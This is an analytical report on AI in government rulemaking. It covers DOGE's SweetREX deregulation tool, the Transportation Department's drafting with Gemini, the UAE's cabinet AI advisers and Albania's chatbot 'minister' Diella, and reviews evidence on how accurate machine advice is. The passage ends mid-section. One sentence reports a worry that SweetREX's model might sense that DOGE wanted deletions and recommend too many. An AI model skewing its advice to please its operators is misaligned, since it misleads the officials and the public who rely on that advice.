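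DOGE planned to add two more functions to SweetREX in August and September 2025. The software would group public comments by argument and, after staff selected arguments for the final rule, email a draft of that rule within minutes. SweetREX therefore reaches drafting, the fourth step of the five-step scale.

### Deletion as the default

The guide tells reviewers that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". A reviewer who wants to keep a section that the model would delete must write three or four sentences, ideally showing that it is essential to the agency's work or legal duties. Deleting a section that the model would keep takes about one sentence. A reviewer who agrees with the model does not have to write anything.

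This is weaker than the default approval of the US phone charge, because someone still has to select AGREE and the agency still has to issue a rule. But a reviewer with hundreds of rows to finish has an obvious reason to agree.

The default also favours the answer that is harder to check. A lawyer can check a YES in minutes by looking up the statutory provision the model cites, but can confirm a NO only by repeating the search. The model may also have missed another law that requires the section, since it saw only the statutes that the Code cites as authority.

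A section can be lawful and useful even when NO is the correct answer. Congress often lets an agency make whatever rules it thinks necessary without requiring any particular one, much as Parliament said the Board of Trade "may" pay grants in *British Oxygen*. Asking only what a statute requires leaves out most of what an agency does with its discretion.

SweetREX also applied nine criteria, which DOGE said it had taken from an executive order and from *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruling that courts must interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. Some criteria are legal, such as whether a regulation goes beyond its statute. Others ask whether its costs appear to outweigh its benefits, whether it impedes innovation and whether it burdens small businesses. But the guide lists only legal texts as inputs to the model. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that a language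 model could not make reasoned judgements about a ruling as vague as *Loper Bright*. That objection may weaken as models improve, but no model can properly weigh the costs of a housing rule without evidence about them.

Another person familiar with the documents worried that the model would detect that DOGE wanted deletions and recommend too many. The public can't easily check whether this happens. DOGE's presentation mentions more than 8,000 words of prompts, but the released version does not include them, and HUD marked a slide titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance" as exempt from disclosure.

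### Half of all federal regulations

In slides dated 1 July 2025, DOGE estimated that about 100,000 of roughly 200,000 federal regulations could be eliminated, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. The target date was January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. Agencies were to finish their lists by 1 September, which DOGE thought would take less than four weeks, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*.

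The official totals are far smaller. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 646 deregulatory actions by the end of September 2025, of which 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. One action can remove many sections, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if DOGE was counting sections, as its spreadsheet suggests, those 218 actions would need to have removed an average of more than 450 sections each to reach 100,000.

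They probably fell far short of that. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that most of the 218 dealt with programmes that were already obsolete. The Department of Agriculture, for example, took credit for deleting tobacco rules from programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. The other 428 actions dealt with guidance, policy letters and internal documents, which are much easier to withdraw.

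These counts stop four months before DOGE's deadline, but later figures do not suggest that a surge followed. Agencies generally have to issue a new rule to repeal an old one, and they issued only 2,441 final rules in total in 2025, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Federal regulation 1st quarter 2026 report* (2026). The government's July 2026 plan listed 702 deregulatory actions, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*.

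DOGE had promised to cut the hours spent on each section by 93%, mostly by automating research and writing. Faster drafting would not remove the political obstacles. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that established companies sometimes defend regulations because compliance costs keep new competitors out.

It is also unclear how many repeals involved SweetREX. In its slides, DOGE credited the tool with "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but that was DOGE's claim about its own product. The documents do not show whether HUD repealed anything on the tool's recommendation. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list SweetREX.

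### Gemini at the Transportation Department

In December 2025 the Transportation Department showed more than 100 of its staff how Gemini could write new rules. ProPublica revealed the plan the following month, using department records and interviews with six employees. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to OIRA review in 30 days. The process normally takes months or years.

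For the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini. It produced something that looked like a proposed rule but, as one employee remembered, lacked the regulatory text that would become law. The presenter was not very concerned about invented facts, since staff could correct them. He also called most of what goes into preambles "word salad", though courts are likely to read the preamble most closely because it is where an agency explains its reasoning.

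Zerzan's reasons were speed and volume. According to meeting notes seen by ProPublica, he told colleagues that a rule only had to be "good enough", not perfect or even very good, and that the department was "flooding the zone". Another department official said many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down, and predicted that humans would eventually only monitor exchanges between AI systems.

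Some employees thought this was reckless. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, so a mistake could kill people. Staff said writing such rules takes knowledge of the subject, the existing regulations and the case law. One feared their job would become proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to catch errors.

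The intern comparison may be unfair to today's models, and a poor demonstration from a few keywords is weak evidence of what Gemini could do with the relevant studies, statutes and engineering data. The stronger objection is to the timetable. If an expert needs three weeks to check a draft that Gemini writes in 20 minutes, the department saves much less time than Zerzan suggested, unless it skips that check.

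The department may also have exaggerated its plans. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI rulemaking, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

### Virginia's review of its own regulations

Virginia gave AI a more limited task. Under Executive Order 51, which Governor Glenn Youngkin signed in July 2025, an AI tool was to scan every state regulation and guidance document and flag contradictions with statutes, redundant provisions, and wording that agencies could simplify. This is the third step of the scale, recommending. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) describes the project as the first state-level use of "agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself, to streamline regulation.

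A contradiction is easier to verify than a missing requirement because a lawyer can compare the two texts. But Virginia's order was also part of a drive to cut requirements, so the state was not looking for places where people needed more protection.

Virginia agencies made most of their cuts before the AI review began. They had already streamlined 26.8% of their regulatory requirements, against a goal of 25% that Youngkin set in 2022, and removed 47.9% of the words in their guidance. *ORM Achievements*, from Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management, gives later totals of 35.7% and 49.2%. The AI review may account for some of the increase, but the office does not attribute any of it to AI, and its list of AI achievements does not mention the review.

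Youngkin left office in January 2026. It is unclear whether his successor, Abigail Spanberger, has kept the review going.

### What a court would ask of an AI-drafted rule

Someone challenging an AI-drafted rule could argue that it is "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the claim McMahon did not decide in the NEH case. In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the Transportation Department had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The Supreme Court overturned the repeal, partly because the department had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency therefore needs good reasons to delete a rule as well as to make one.

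Under *State Farm*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it:

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignores an important aspect of the problem
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- gives an explanation too implausible to reflect a difference of opinion or the agency's expertise.

The agency must also disclose its real reasons and respond to significant public comments.

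In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis apply agencies' legal duties to rules that a language model writes and officials barely read. Courts already require agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain their assumptions and methods, so Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency using a language model should have to justify that use and explain how it chose, prompted and tested the model. They say DOGE allowed 12 minutes to review a proposal, and argue that an official who approves the output in that time has not really deliberated and that the published reasons may be "contrived".

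Ascher and Lewis's argument about prejudgement is weaker. A court can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", and they suggest that a prompt could have the same effect on a model. But they know of no case in which anyone has proved this about an official. In addition, the duty to keep an open mind applies to the person who makes the decision. That person can tell a model to argue for one side, as a client might instruct a lawyer, and still be open to persuasion.

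Other critics worry that nobody can fully trace how a model reached its answer, which is known as the "black box" problem. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a union body, said this could trouble a court reviewing an agency's reasoning, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). Notice & Comment adds that agencies usually buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial products, which give them little power to find out how the company trained the model. The model could therefore rely on a factor that Congress ruled out, such as race, without the agency knowing.

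Officials' minds, like language models, are hard to inspect, and courts mostly avoid trying. They examine the agency's evidence and its written explanation. Junior staff have long drafted preambles for agency heads, and a court does not normally ask who wrote the first version. If the evidence supports a rule and an official understands and adopts the reasons for it, a model's help with the writing should not make the rule arbitrary. The difficulty of inspecting a model matters much more if the agency's only reason for a choice is that the model recommended it.

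### Where a model's draft could pass the test

Jordan Ascher, who helped set out these duties, also makes a case for careful use in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026). He compares a language model to a capable junior employee, whose work can be useful but always needs checking. He suggests that agencies avoid using a model where checking its answer would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but could not easily check a claim that it is consistent with all of them.

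By that standard, research before a proposal is the safest use to start with. A model can summarise the literature, set out competing options and look for weaknesses in the agency's preferred one. Errors at this stage still matter, but staff have time to find them. Ascher recommends asking the model the same question several times, because different answers reveal uncertainty, and showing reviewers the prompts so they can spot leading questions.

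Officials should remain the ones who choose the policy. SweetREX partly reversed this, since the model proposed deletions and officials had to justify keeping a rule. If an official accepts a deletion only because it is the default, the preamble will give the model's explanation instead of the official's real reason. Legal arguments for a repeal carry a further risk, because after *Loper Bright* courts interpret the statute themselves and owe no deference to the agency's view, whoever drafted it.

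Once officials have chosen a policy and know why, a model can draft the regulation's preamble. Staff would have to check every citation and factual claim. "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," warns Bridget Dooling, an administrative law professor whom Ascher quotes.

Agencies already use AI to process public comments, the hardest step to judge. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to label commenters as for, against or neutral, and the Transportation Department uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand, regulation scholar Cary Coglianese told a panel, according to Government Executive. Software can sort comments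 quickly and fairly well.

In rulemaking, the arguments in comments matter more than the number of comments. An agency may ignore 10,000 form letters that make no argument, yet lose in court because it failed to answer one engineer who found a flaw in its calculations. A tool that labels sentiment or groups similar comments could put that engineer's letter in a large group labelled "against". One federal appeals court has said that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments, and a skewed AI summary would presumably raise the same problem. SweetREX's design carried another risk, because staff selected which arguments to include in the final rule. They could lawfully leave out trivial ones, but not a significant objection they would rather not answer.

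Ascher suggests testing a model on comments from past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's own. This would give the agency an error rate to defend in court. The test would also need to measure whether the model finds rare but important objections, since a model could miss them and still have a high average score.

### Has any AI-drafted rule taken effect?

An employee told ProPublica that by January 2026 the Transportation Department had used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration but had not yet published it. DOGE's claim about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that there may be others. They are hard to identify because agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings, according to Dooling's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Without that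 acknowledgment, challengers must find out for themselves that a model wrote a rule before they can contest it on those grounds.

The courts' presumption of regularity makes this harder. Judges assume that officials did their jobs properly unless evidence suggests otherwise, so they seldom let challengers search internal drafts. Dooling argues that the presumption was more reasonable when everyone could assume that agencies wrote their own rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption. Dooling and Potter warned in *Regulatory Body Shops* that relying on contractors could damage an agency's reasoning and make its rules legally vulnerable.

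In the NEH case, ChatGPT's role came to light only after the judge ordered the government to search its records properly. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, urges people to ask about AI in their comments on proposed rules and to press for disclosure in court. He concedes that the argument against rubber-stamping a model's draft is untested. If the draft contains visible mistakes, challengers can rely on more familiar grounds, because a court can overturn a rule that contradicts its own evidence or leaves a serious objection unanswered, even if the court never learns how the rule was written.

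## AI in the cabinet: the United Arab Emirates and Albania

While US agencies were trying out language models on their regulations, two other governments brought AI into the cabinet. In September 2025, Albania gave the title of minister to a chatbot called Diella, and its prime minister promised that Diella would decide who won public contracts. A year later, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) approved 32 AI advisers to assess the policies and laws that come before its ministers. Both governments have published much more about their plans than about what the systems have done.

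### The UAE gives AI an advisory seat

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai, is also the federal prime minister and chairs the cabinet. In April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into lawmaking. The plan was to link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services in one database, so that software could track a law's effects and suggest amendments. The government expected to make laws up to 70% faster. That forecast is hard to assess without knowing how much of the usual delay comes from drafting rather than negotiation between ministries.

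Two months later Sheikh Mohammed announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, it would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would support decision-making, give technical advice and analyse decisions immediately. He did not say whether ministers would get this analysis before they voted or only afterwards.

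The UAE's 1971 constitution does not provide for advisory cabinet members. It requires ministers to be citizens and the cabinet to decide by majority vote, so the AI system presumably has no vote.

### Half of government in two years

In April 2026 the government set a far more ambitious target, for AI agents to take over half of government sectors, services and operations within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, an official announcement, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". That would put the agents on the last step of the five-step scale.

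The announcement does not explain how the government will measure half. An agency that uses an AI agent to send appointment reminders might count as much as one that lets an agent refuse licences.

Ministers have a personal reason to adopt the agents quickly, because the government will assess them on how well and how fast they do so. A minister who delayed an agent because it made too many mistakes could look slow. In May the cabinet told each ministry to form a team, led by its minister, to carry out the change. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, these teams will also set the targets and indicators for judging the results, so ministers will help define what counts as success in their own assessments.

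At the same meeting, the cabinet approved AI training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, and a first list of services to convert. It also ordered the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care, which will cover licensing, legal liability and patients' rights. The announcements about AI in the cabinet's own work do not mention a similar law.

### What the 32 advisers do

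On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes it as 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse the programmes, policies and legislation brought before ministers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal, compare it with "global best practice" and national priorities, and make recommendations. This puts the system on the third step of the scale.

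The advisers must draw their recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources". Such a list could keep out unreliable material and make a recommendation easier to check, but it gives whoever approves the sources a lot of influence. If the list contained an industry's own estimate of what a pollution rule would cost and left out the health studies, the advisers could correctly analyse everything they had and still give ministers a one-sided recommendation.

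The system serves two bodies that are supposed to consider proposals in turn. The Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews policies and legislation and makes recommendations to the cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. If both bodies rely on the same AI analysis, the cabinet is less likely to catch an error that the council missed. Sheikh Mohammed said the system would work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions and their implementation, so it may end up reporting on how well its own recommendations worked.

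At the September meeting, ministers also approved rules for self-driving vehicles, an AI curriculum for every school, an ecotourism policy, and the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements. No minister could study all of that closely, so ministers have good reason to want help, and a short recommendation from an AI adviser could carry great weight.

### A separate system for issuing decisions

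The same day, ministers approved a second system, which will issue the cabinet's decisions "within a governed framework" with help from AI agents and the 32 advisers. Dubai Media Office covers the system in one sentence, giving its purposes as continuity of work and fast decision-making.

This could be a modest change in which software drafts the text of a decision, sends it to ministers between meetings and collects their votes. It could also mean that decisions are approved by default, or that agents issue routine decisions themselves. The wording fits all three, which range from the fourth to the fifth step of the scale.

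### What the announcements leave out

The September announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the two systems. It does not state:

- which AI models the advisers use, or which companies supply them
- what instructions the advisers work under
- which sources are on the approved list, and who chose them
- how often the advisers make mistakes, or whether anyone tested them before the launch
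- who can overrule a recommendation, and whether that person must give reasons
- whether a minister must approve each decision that the separate system issues.

It does mention the principles of confidentiality for the matters under discussion and compliance with the country's cybersecurity standards. The secrecy is not surprising, since cabinets everywhere keep their discussions private, but it will make the other details harder to obtain.

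None of these announcements gives an example of a recommendation that ministers accepted or rejected. The National Artificial Intelligence System was due to start in January 2026, yet the September announcement calls the Cabinet AI Advisor new and does not mention the earlier system. The advisor may be the same project under a different name, or it may have replaced the earlier system. The announcements show what the cabinet approved, but they are weak evidence of how ministers use AI from week to week.

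### Who could contest the advice in the UAE

A challenger would normally have to contest the law or decision that followed from a recommendation, not the recommendation itself. Under the UAE constitution, an emirate can ask the Federal Supreme Court whether a federal law is constitutional, and a court hearing a case can refer a similar question to it. Federal courts also hear administrative disputes between people and the federal government. A company that lost its licence under a new regulation could challenge that decision, and might get a court to refer the regulation to the Federal Supreme Court.

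Such a company would struggle to make the AI's role part of its case. The constitution makes the cabinet's deliberations secret, so the company might never learn that an AI adviser had recommended the regulation.

The UAE's parliament, the Federal National Council, has limited power to intervene. The rulers of the emirates appoint half of its 40 members, and an electoral college chooses the rest. Members can question ministers and propose changes to bills, but the President can enact a bill over their objections if the Supreme Council, made up of the seven rulers, agrees. Ministers answer politically to the President and the Supreme Council. The people best placed to reject the AI's advice therefore include the President, whose directives set the April target, and Sheikh Mohammed, who launched the advisers.

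### Albania's chatbot becomes a minister

Diella, whose name means "sun" in Albanian, started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where people apply for official documents and services. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026), the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

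Prime Minister Edi Rama promoted the chatbot that September, at the start of his fourth term. Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025) reported that he would entrust it with all decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and that the tenders would become "100 per cent corruption-free". Taken literally, this promise would move procurement to the fifth step of the scale.

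Diella's legal status rested on two decrees by President Bajram Begaj, one appointing Rama and the other appointing his ministers. The decrees made Diella part of Rama's responsibilities. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described them at the time as creating a virtual ministry, but a court later found that they had not created a ministry.

### Must a minister be a person?

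Albania's constitution gives good reason to think so. Only someone eligible to be a member of parliament can become a minister, and ministers must answer members' questions. They can also go to prison. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court considered whether a criminal court could suspend the deputy prime minister from office. The judges could not agree on the suspension, but the court's summary in its *Periodical Bulletin of Decisions* (2026) says that ministers share the immunity of members of parliament and remain criminally liable like anyone else.

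According to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*, the opposition Democratic Party argued that having Diella in the cabinet undermines the constitutional structure of government, because a program cannot take responsibility for its choices. The party's parliamentary leader, Gazment Bardhi, called Diella propaganda meant to hide the administration's failings.

Rama answered that he was responsible. When Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, addressed parliament in September 2025, it used part of his speaking time. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes Rama explaining that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. The speech included a complaint that critics had called Diella unconstitutional.

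This answer resembles the *Carltona* principle in Britain, under which a minister answers to Parliament for what officials do. It addresses the complaint that nobody could be held to account. But if Rama answers for everything Diella does, Diella is a tool of the prime minister's office, and calling it a minister only confuses people about who made a decision. Rama also couldn't examine each tender himself, so his responsibility might amount to little more than apologising after a mistake.

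### Why the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that dealt with Diella. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed the court's full statement, which considers three possible grounds for hearing the case:

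- The court can review general rules. The judges found that the decrees affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures.
- It can settle disputes between public bodies over their powers. The applicants were not one of the bodies in such a dispute, and it did not directly harm them.
- It can decide whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. The judges found that Diella did not hold one.

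The court gave fuller reasons on 9 November, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The judges described Diella as an AI program that the state uses to process data in public procurement and that has no legal capacity or rights of its own. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

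The opposition lost largely because the court agreed with its main point that a program cannot be a minister, which meant there was no minister's appointment to review. The decrees remain in force and Rama can keep using the title, but it carries no legal power.

The court's statement also sets out the broader principle that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. If the government let Diella award a contract by itself, a losing bidder could cite this principle and argue that nobody with legal authority had made the decision. The bidder might not succeed, because the judges did not need the principle to reject the case and did not consider whether parliament could pass a law allowing automated awards, as Australia's did for some disability insurance decisions.

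### What Diella has done in procurement

There is little evidence that Diella has decided any tender. In August 2026, almost a year after Rama's promise, bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that he said Diella would "eventually" help to monitor state purchases and evaluate bids. The Constitutional Court's description suggests that the state already uses Diella to process procurement data, but the judges may have been describing its intended purpose. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, wrote that the full extent of Diella's abilities was not yet known.

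Rama's description of Diella has become more modest. At the United Nations in September 2026, he called it an AI "instrument", created to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of taking kickbacks and rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. Startmag reports that the special anti-corruption prosecutor's office ordered house arrest for the agency's director and deputy director. These are allegations, and the reports do not suggest that anyone used Diella to rig a tender.

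They do show the limits of Rama's promise. Even if a program can't take a bribe, the people who write a tender's requirements can, and they can write them so that only one company qualifies. A program that scored the bids perfectly would still choose that company. Prosecutors also suspect that people used threats and pressure to keep competitors out, which software that checks only the submitted bids would miss too. AI could still help by comparing thousands of contracts and flagging suspicious ones for investigators, which is much closer to Rama's later idea of monitoring than to his original promise.

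### The actor behind the avatar

Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an Albanian film and theatre actor. In February 2026, Bisha sued the government in the Administrative Court in Tirana. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) lists the Council of Ministers and a state-owned company among the defendants. Bisha says her agreement covered only the assistant on e-Albania, not a minister who appears in parliament. The government denies wrongdoing, and the case was still undecided that spring, when the Constitutional Court was considering the decrees.

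The dispute is mainly about contract and privacy, but it also shows who is legally responsible for Diella. Bisha had to sue the institutions behind the program because Diella has no legal capacity and so cannot be a defendant or pay damages.

### Influence without a title

Albania's experiment drew a constitutional challenge within months, although Diella may not have decided anything. Diella's ministerial title was easy to challenge because it appeared in a presidential decree and seemed to conflict with the rules on who can be a minister. The Emirati AI advisers have no such title, and ministers keep the formal power to decide, so there is no obvious legal ground for a challenge even if the advisers influence every subject the cabinet discusses.

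This arrangement would probably have passed the American test from the phone charges case, because ministers can still say no. The judges in *New London College*, the British student visa case, and in SCHUFA looked instead at what happened in practice. A court doing the same in the UAE would need to know how often ministers had changed or rejected a recommendation, and whether they had seen other evidence.

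Those records would be useful even in a country where no court is likely to ask for them. If ministers also recorded their reasons, the government could check whether they had spotted the problems in recommendations that later turned out badly.

The UAE's separate system for issuing decisions needs closer attention than its AI advisers. If ministers still vote on every decision, the AI remains an adviser, however persuasive. But if some decisions take effect because nobody objected in time, the UAE has given AI, without calling it a minister, a power that Albania's Constitutional Court said a technological tool cannot acquire.

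## How good machine advice is, and whether officials correct it

The UAE has not published how often its AI advisers make mistakes or how often ministers reject their recommendations. Researchers have measured both in other settings. On narrow tasks with a known answer, machine advice is often as good as an official's and sometimes better. Officials correct it inconsistently, and some government evaluations don't show whether reviewers agreed with a tool because it was accurate or because they tended to defer to it.

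### Bail: a prediction with a known answer

The best-known evidence that a program can predict better than officials comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court if released. The study predates today's language models and used a statistical model, which the researchers trained and tested on about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013.

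They estimated that releasing people in the order the model ranked them would have cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% with no rise in missed dates. The judges had released almost half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, so the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones who handled similar cases. From the defendants the lenient judges had released, they used the model to pick those it would also have jailed, until the jailing rate matched the strict judges'. They then counted the missed court dates among the rest.

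The method works because courts record missed court dates, the result is known within months, and the law made this outcome the only criterion. Most policy advice has none of these features. A cabinet considering a sugar tax may want better health, more revenue and no extra burden on poor families. It may wait years for results, and it can't observe what would have happened without the tax.

### Sorting what the public wrote

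Governments have tested language models more thoroughly on public consultations than on most other policy work. Officials draw up a list of themes for each question and mark which themes each response mentions. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses.

The usual measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision)

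Recall is the share of the correct themes that the tool found. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that were correct. If a reviewer marks a response with themes A and C and the tool marks only A, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a British tool that runs on Google's Gemini models. People coded 9,100 consultation responses without seeing the tool's answers, and the tool scored 0.75 against their coding. On a subset of questions coded by more than one person, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other.

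The model was less reliable at drawing up the list of themes. It found 124 of the 165 themes that human coders had identified, and about half of its own themes matched nothing on their lists. Those extra themes could be real points that the coders missed or things the model made up, and the department did not separate the two.

The tool's score rose to 0.93 on live consultations, where reviewers started from the tool's answers and changed the ones they disagreed with. The department acknowledges that this risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring may not explain the whole increase, because the two tests used different data and the department had upgraded its models for some of the live work.

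A second British tool, Consult, was tested in a larger trial on a consultation about health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, reports in its *Consult Evaluation* (2025) that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses.

| Comparison | Did people see the tool's answer first? | Responses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport tool and human coders | No | 9,100 | 0.75 |
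| Transport tool and reviewers, live | Yes | 720 | 0.93 |
| Consult and one reviewer | Yes | 70,738 | 0.82 |
| Two reviewers of Consult's answers | Yes | 17,000 | 0.71 |

The last two rows show that agreement was higher between Consult and its reviewers than between the reviewers themselves. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, but this does not follow, because a mediocre tool could produce the same pattern if its reviewers changed little. Two people who edit the same draft will usually each end up closer to the draft than to each other, because they make different edits. Reviewers left 73% of Consult's answers unchanged. If two reviewers each did that independently, both would leave the same answer alone only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), though they would match on some of the rest by making the same change.

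The reviewers did make changes, though, adding 19,047 themes and removing 6,498. They took a median of 19 seconds per response, but the responses they cleared in under five seconds averaged only 14 words, so their speed does not by itself show carelessness. On responses that came through a campaign website, the agreement score between Consult and the reviewers was only 0.42 to 0.46 in the first round, so the reviewers must have rewritten much of Consult's work. The score rose to 0.86 in the second round. The evaluation does not explain the rise, which may reflect a better list of themes.

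The reviewers' changes hardly affected the ranking of themes in the main consultation, and common themes moved by half a place on average. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (Makinson and colleagues, 2025) found the same in an earlier trial in Scotland, where the F1 score was 0.76. A minister who only wants to know which complaints were most common can probably rely on either tool.

The transport tool also looks for "golden insights", points that few people mention but that could matter for policy, such as one engineer's objection among 10,000 form letters. Reviewers kept about 90% of them in live use, but the blind test covered only the main themes, so there is no independent check on what the tool missed. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and found that language models' summaries tended to under-represent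 minority views. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compared 46 models with human experts on 150 invented interviews. Several models matched experienced coders overall, but they varied in how well they recognised needs expressed indirectly.

Current models can do better than some of these results suggest. The Scottish trial used GPT-4, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*, and that model is now several generations old. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on similar work. The best cheap ones agreed with the reference answers 97% to 99% of the time, far more often than the model behind the first ChatGPT did. However, three stronger AI models set the reference answers, and Haman kept only the items on which all three agreed, which removed many of the hard cases.

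### Forecasting what a policy will do

To recommend a policy, an adviser also has to predict its effects. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of 36 studies, nearly all randomised trials, and had them forecast 1,459 results. The models had no internet access, and the results came out in 2026, after the models' training data ended.

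GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, answered 862 of these questions, from the 21 most recent papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a measure of how widely an outcome varies between people. For exam scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is 0.8 of a point. Simply predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082, or 1.2 points.

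The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also somewhat informative. Each model gave a range that should contain the true result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the result fell inside the range in 75% to 83% of cases, and wider ranges went with larger errors.

Vivalt did not ask people the same questions, so the study cannot show that models beat economists or officials. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found models well behind experts at predicting world events. But by July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that models had probably caught up with "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records, so forecasting results from 2025 are already out of date.

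Other limits come more from the evidence than from the models. Vivalt could use only a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the study plans, mostly because the papers reported no matching result. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, which may have made their results easier to forecast. A trial tests a defined change on a defined group, whereas a national policy can shift prices and wages for people it did not target.

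A few papers accounted for most of the large errors. Models may do especially badly on surprising results. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested them on published research in economics and social science and found that they systematically failed on counter-intuitive findings. An adviser with this weakness would mostly confirm what officials already expected. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) found a related problem in two trials that raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. Models trained on a pilot could reproduce the vaccination rate in each group, but that did not mean they could predict how people would respond to an intervention.

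Even with a perfect forecast, officials would have to decide how much risk to accept. Vivalt ranked the possible results in two ways, by expected effect and by the upper end of the forecast range, and switching between them changed 21% to 40% of the top tenth. A cautious minister and one willing to gamble on a large gain could therefore fund different programmes based on the same forecasts.

### Political slant and the person asking

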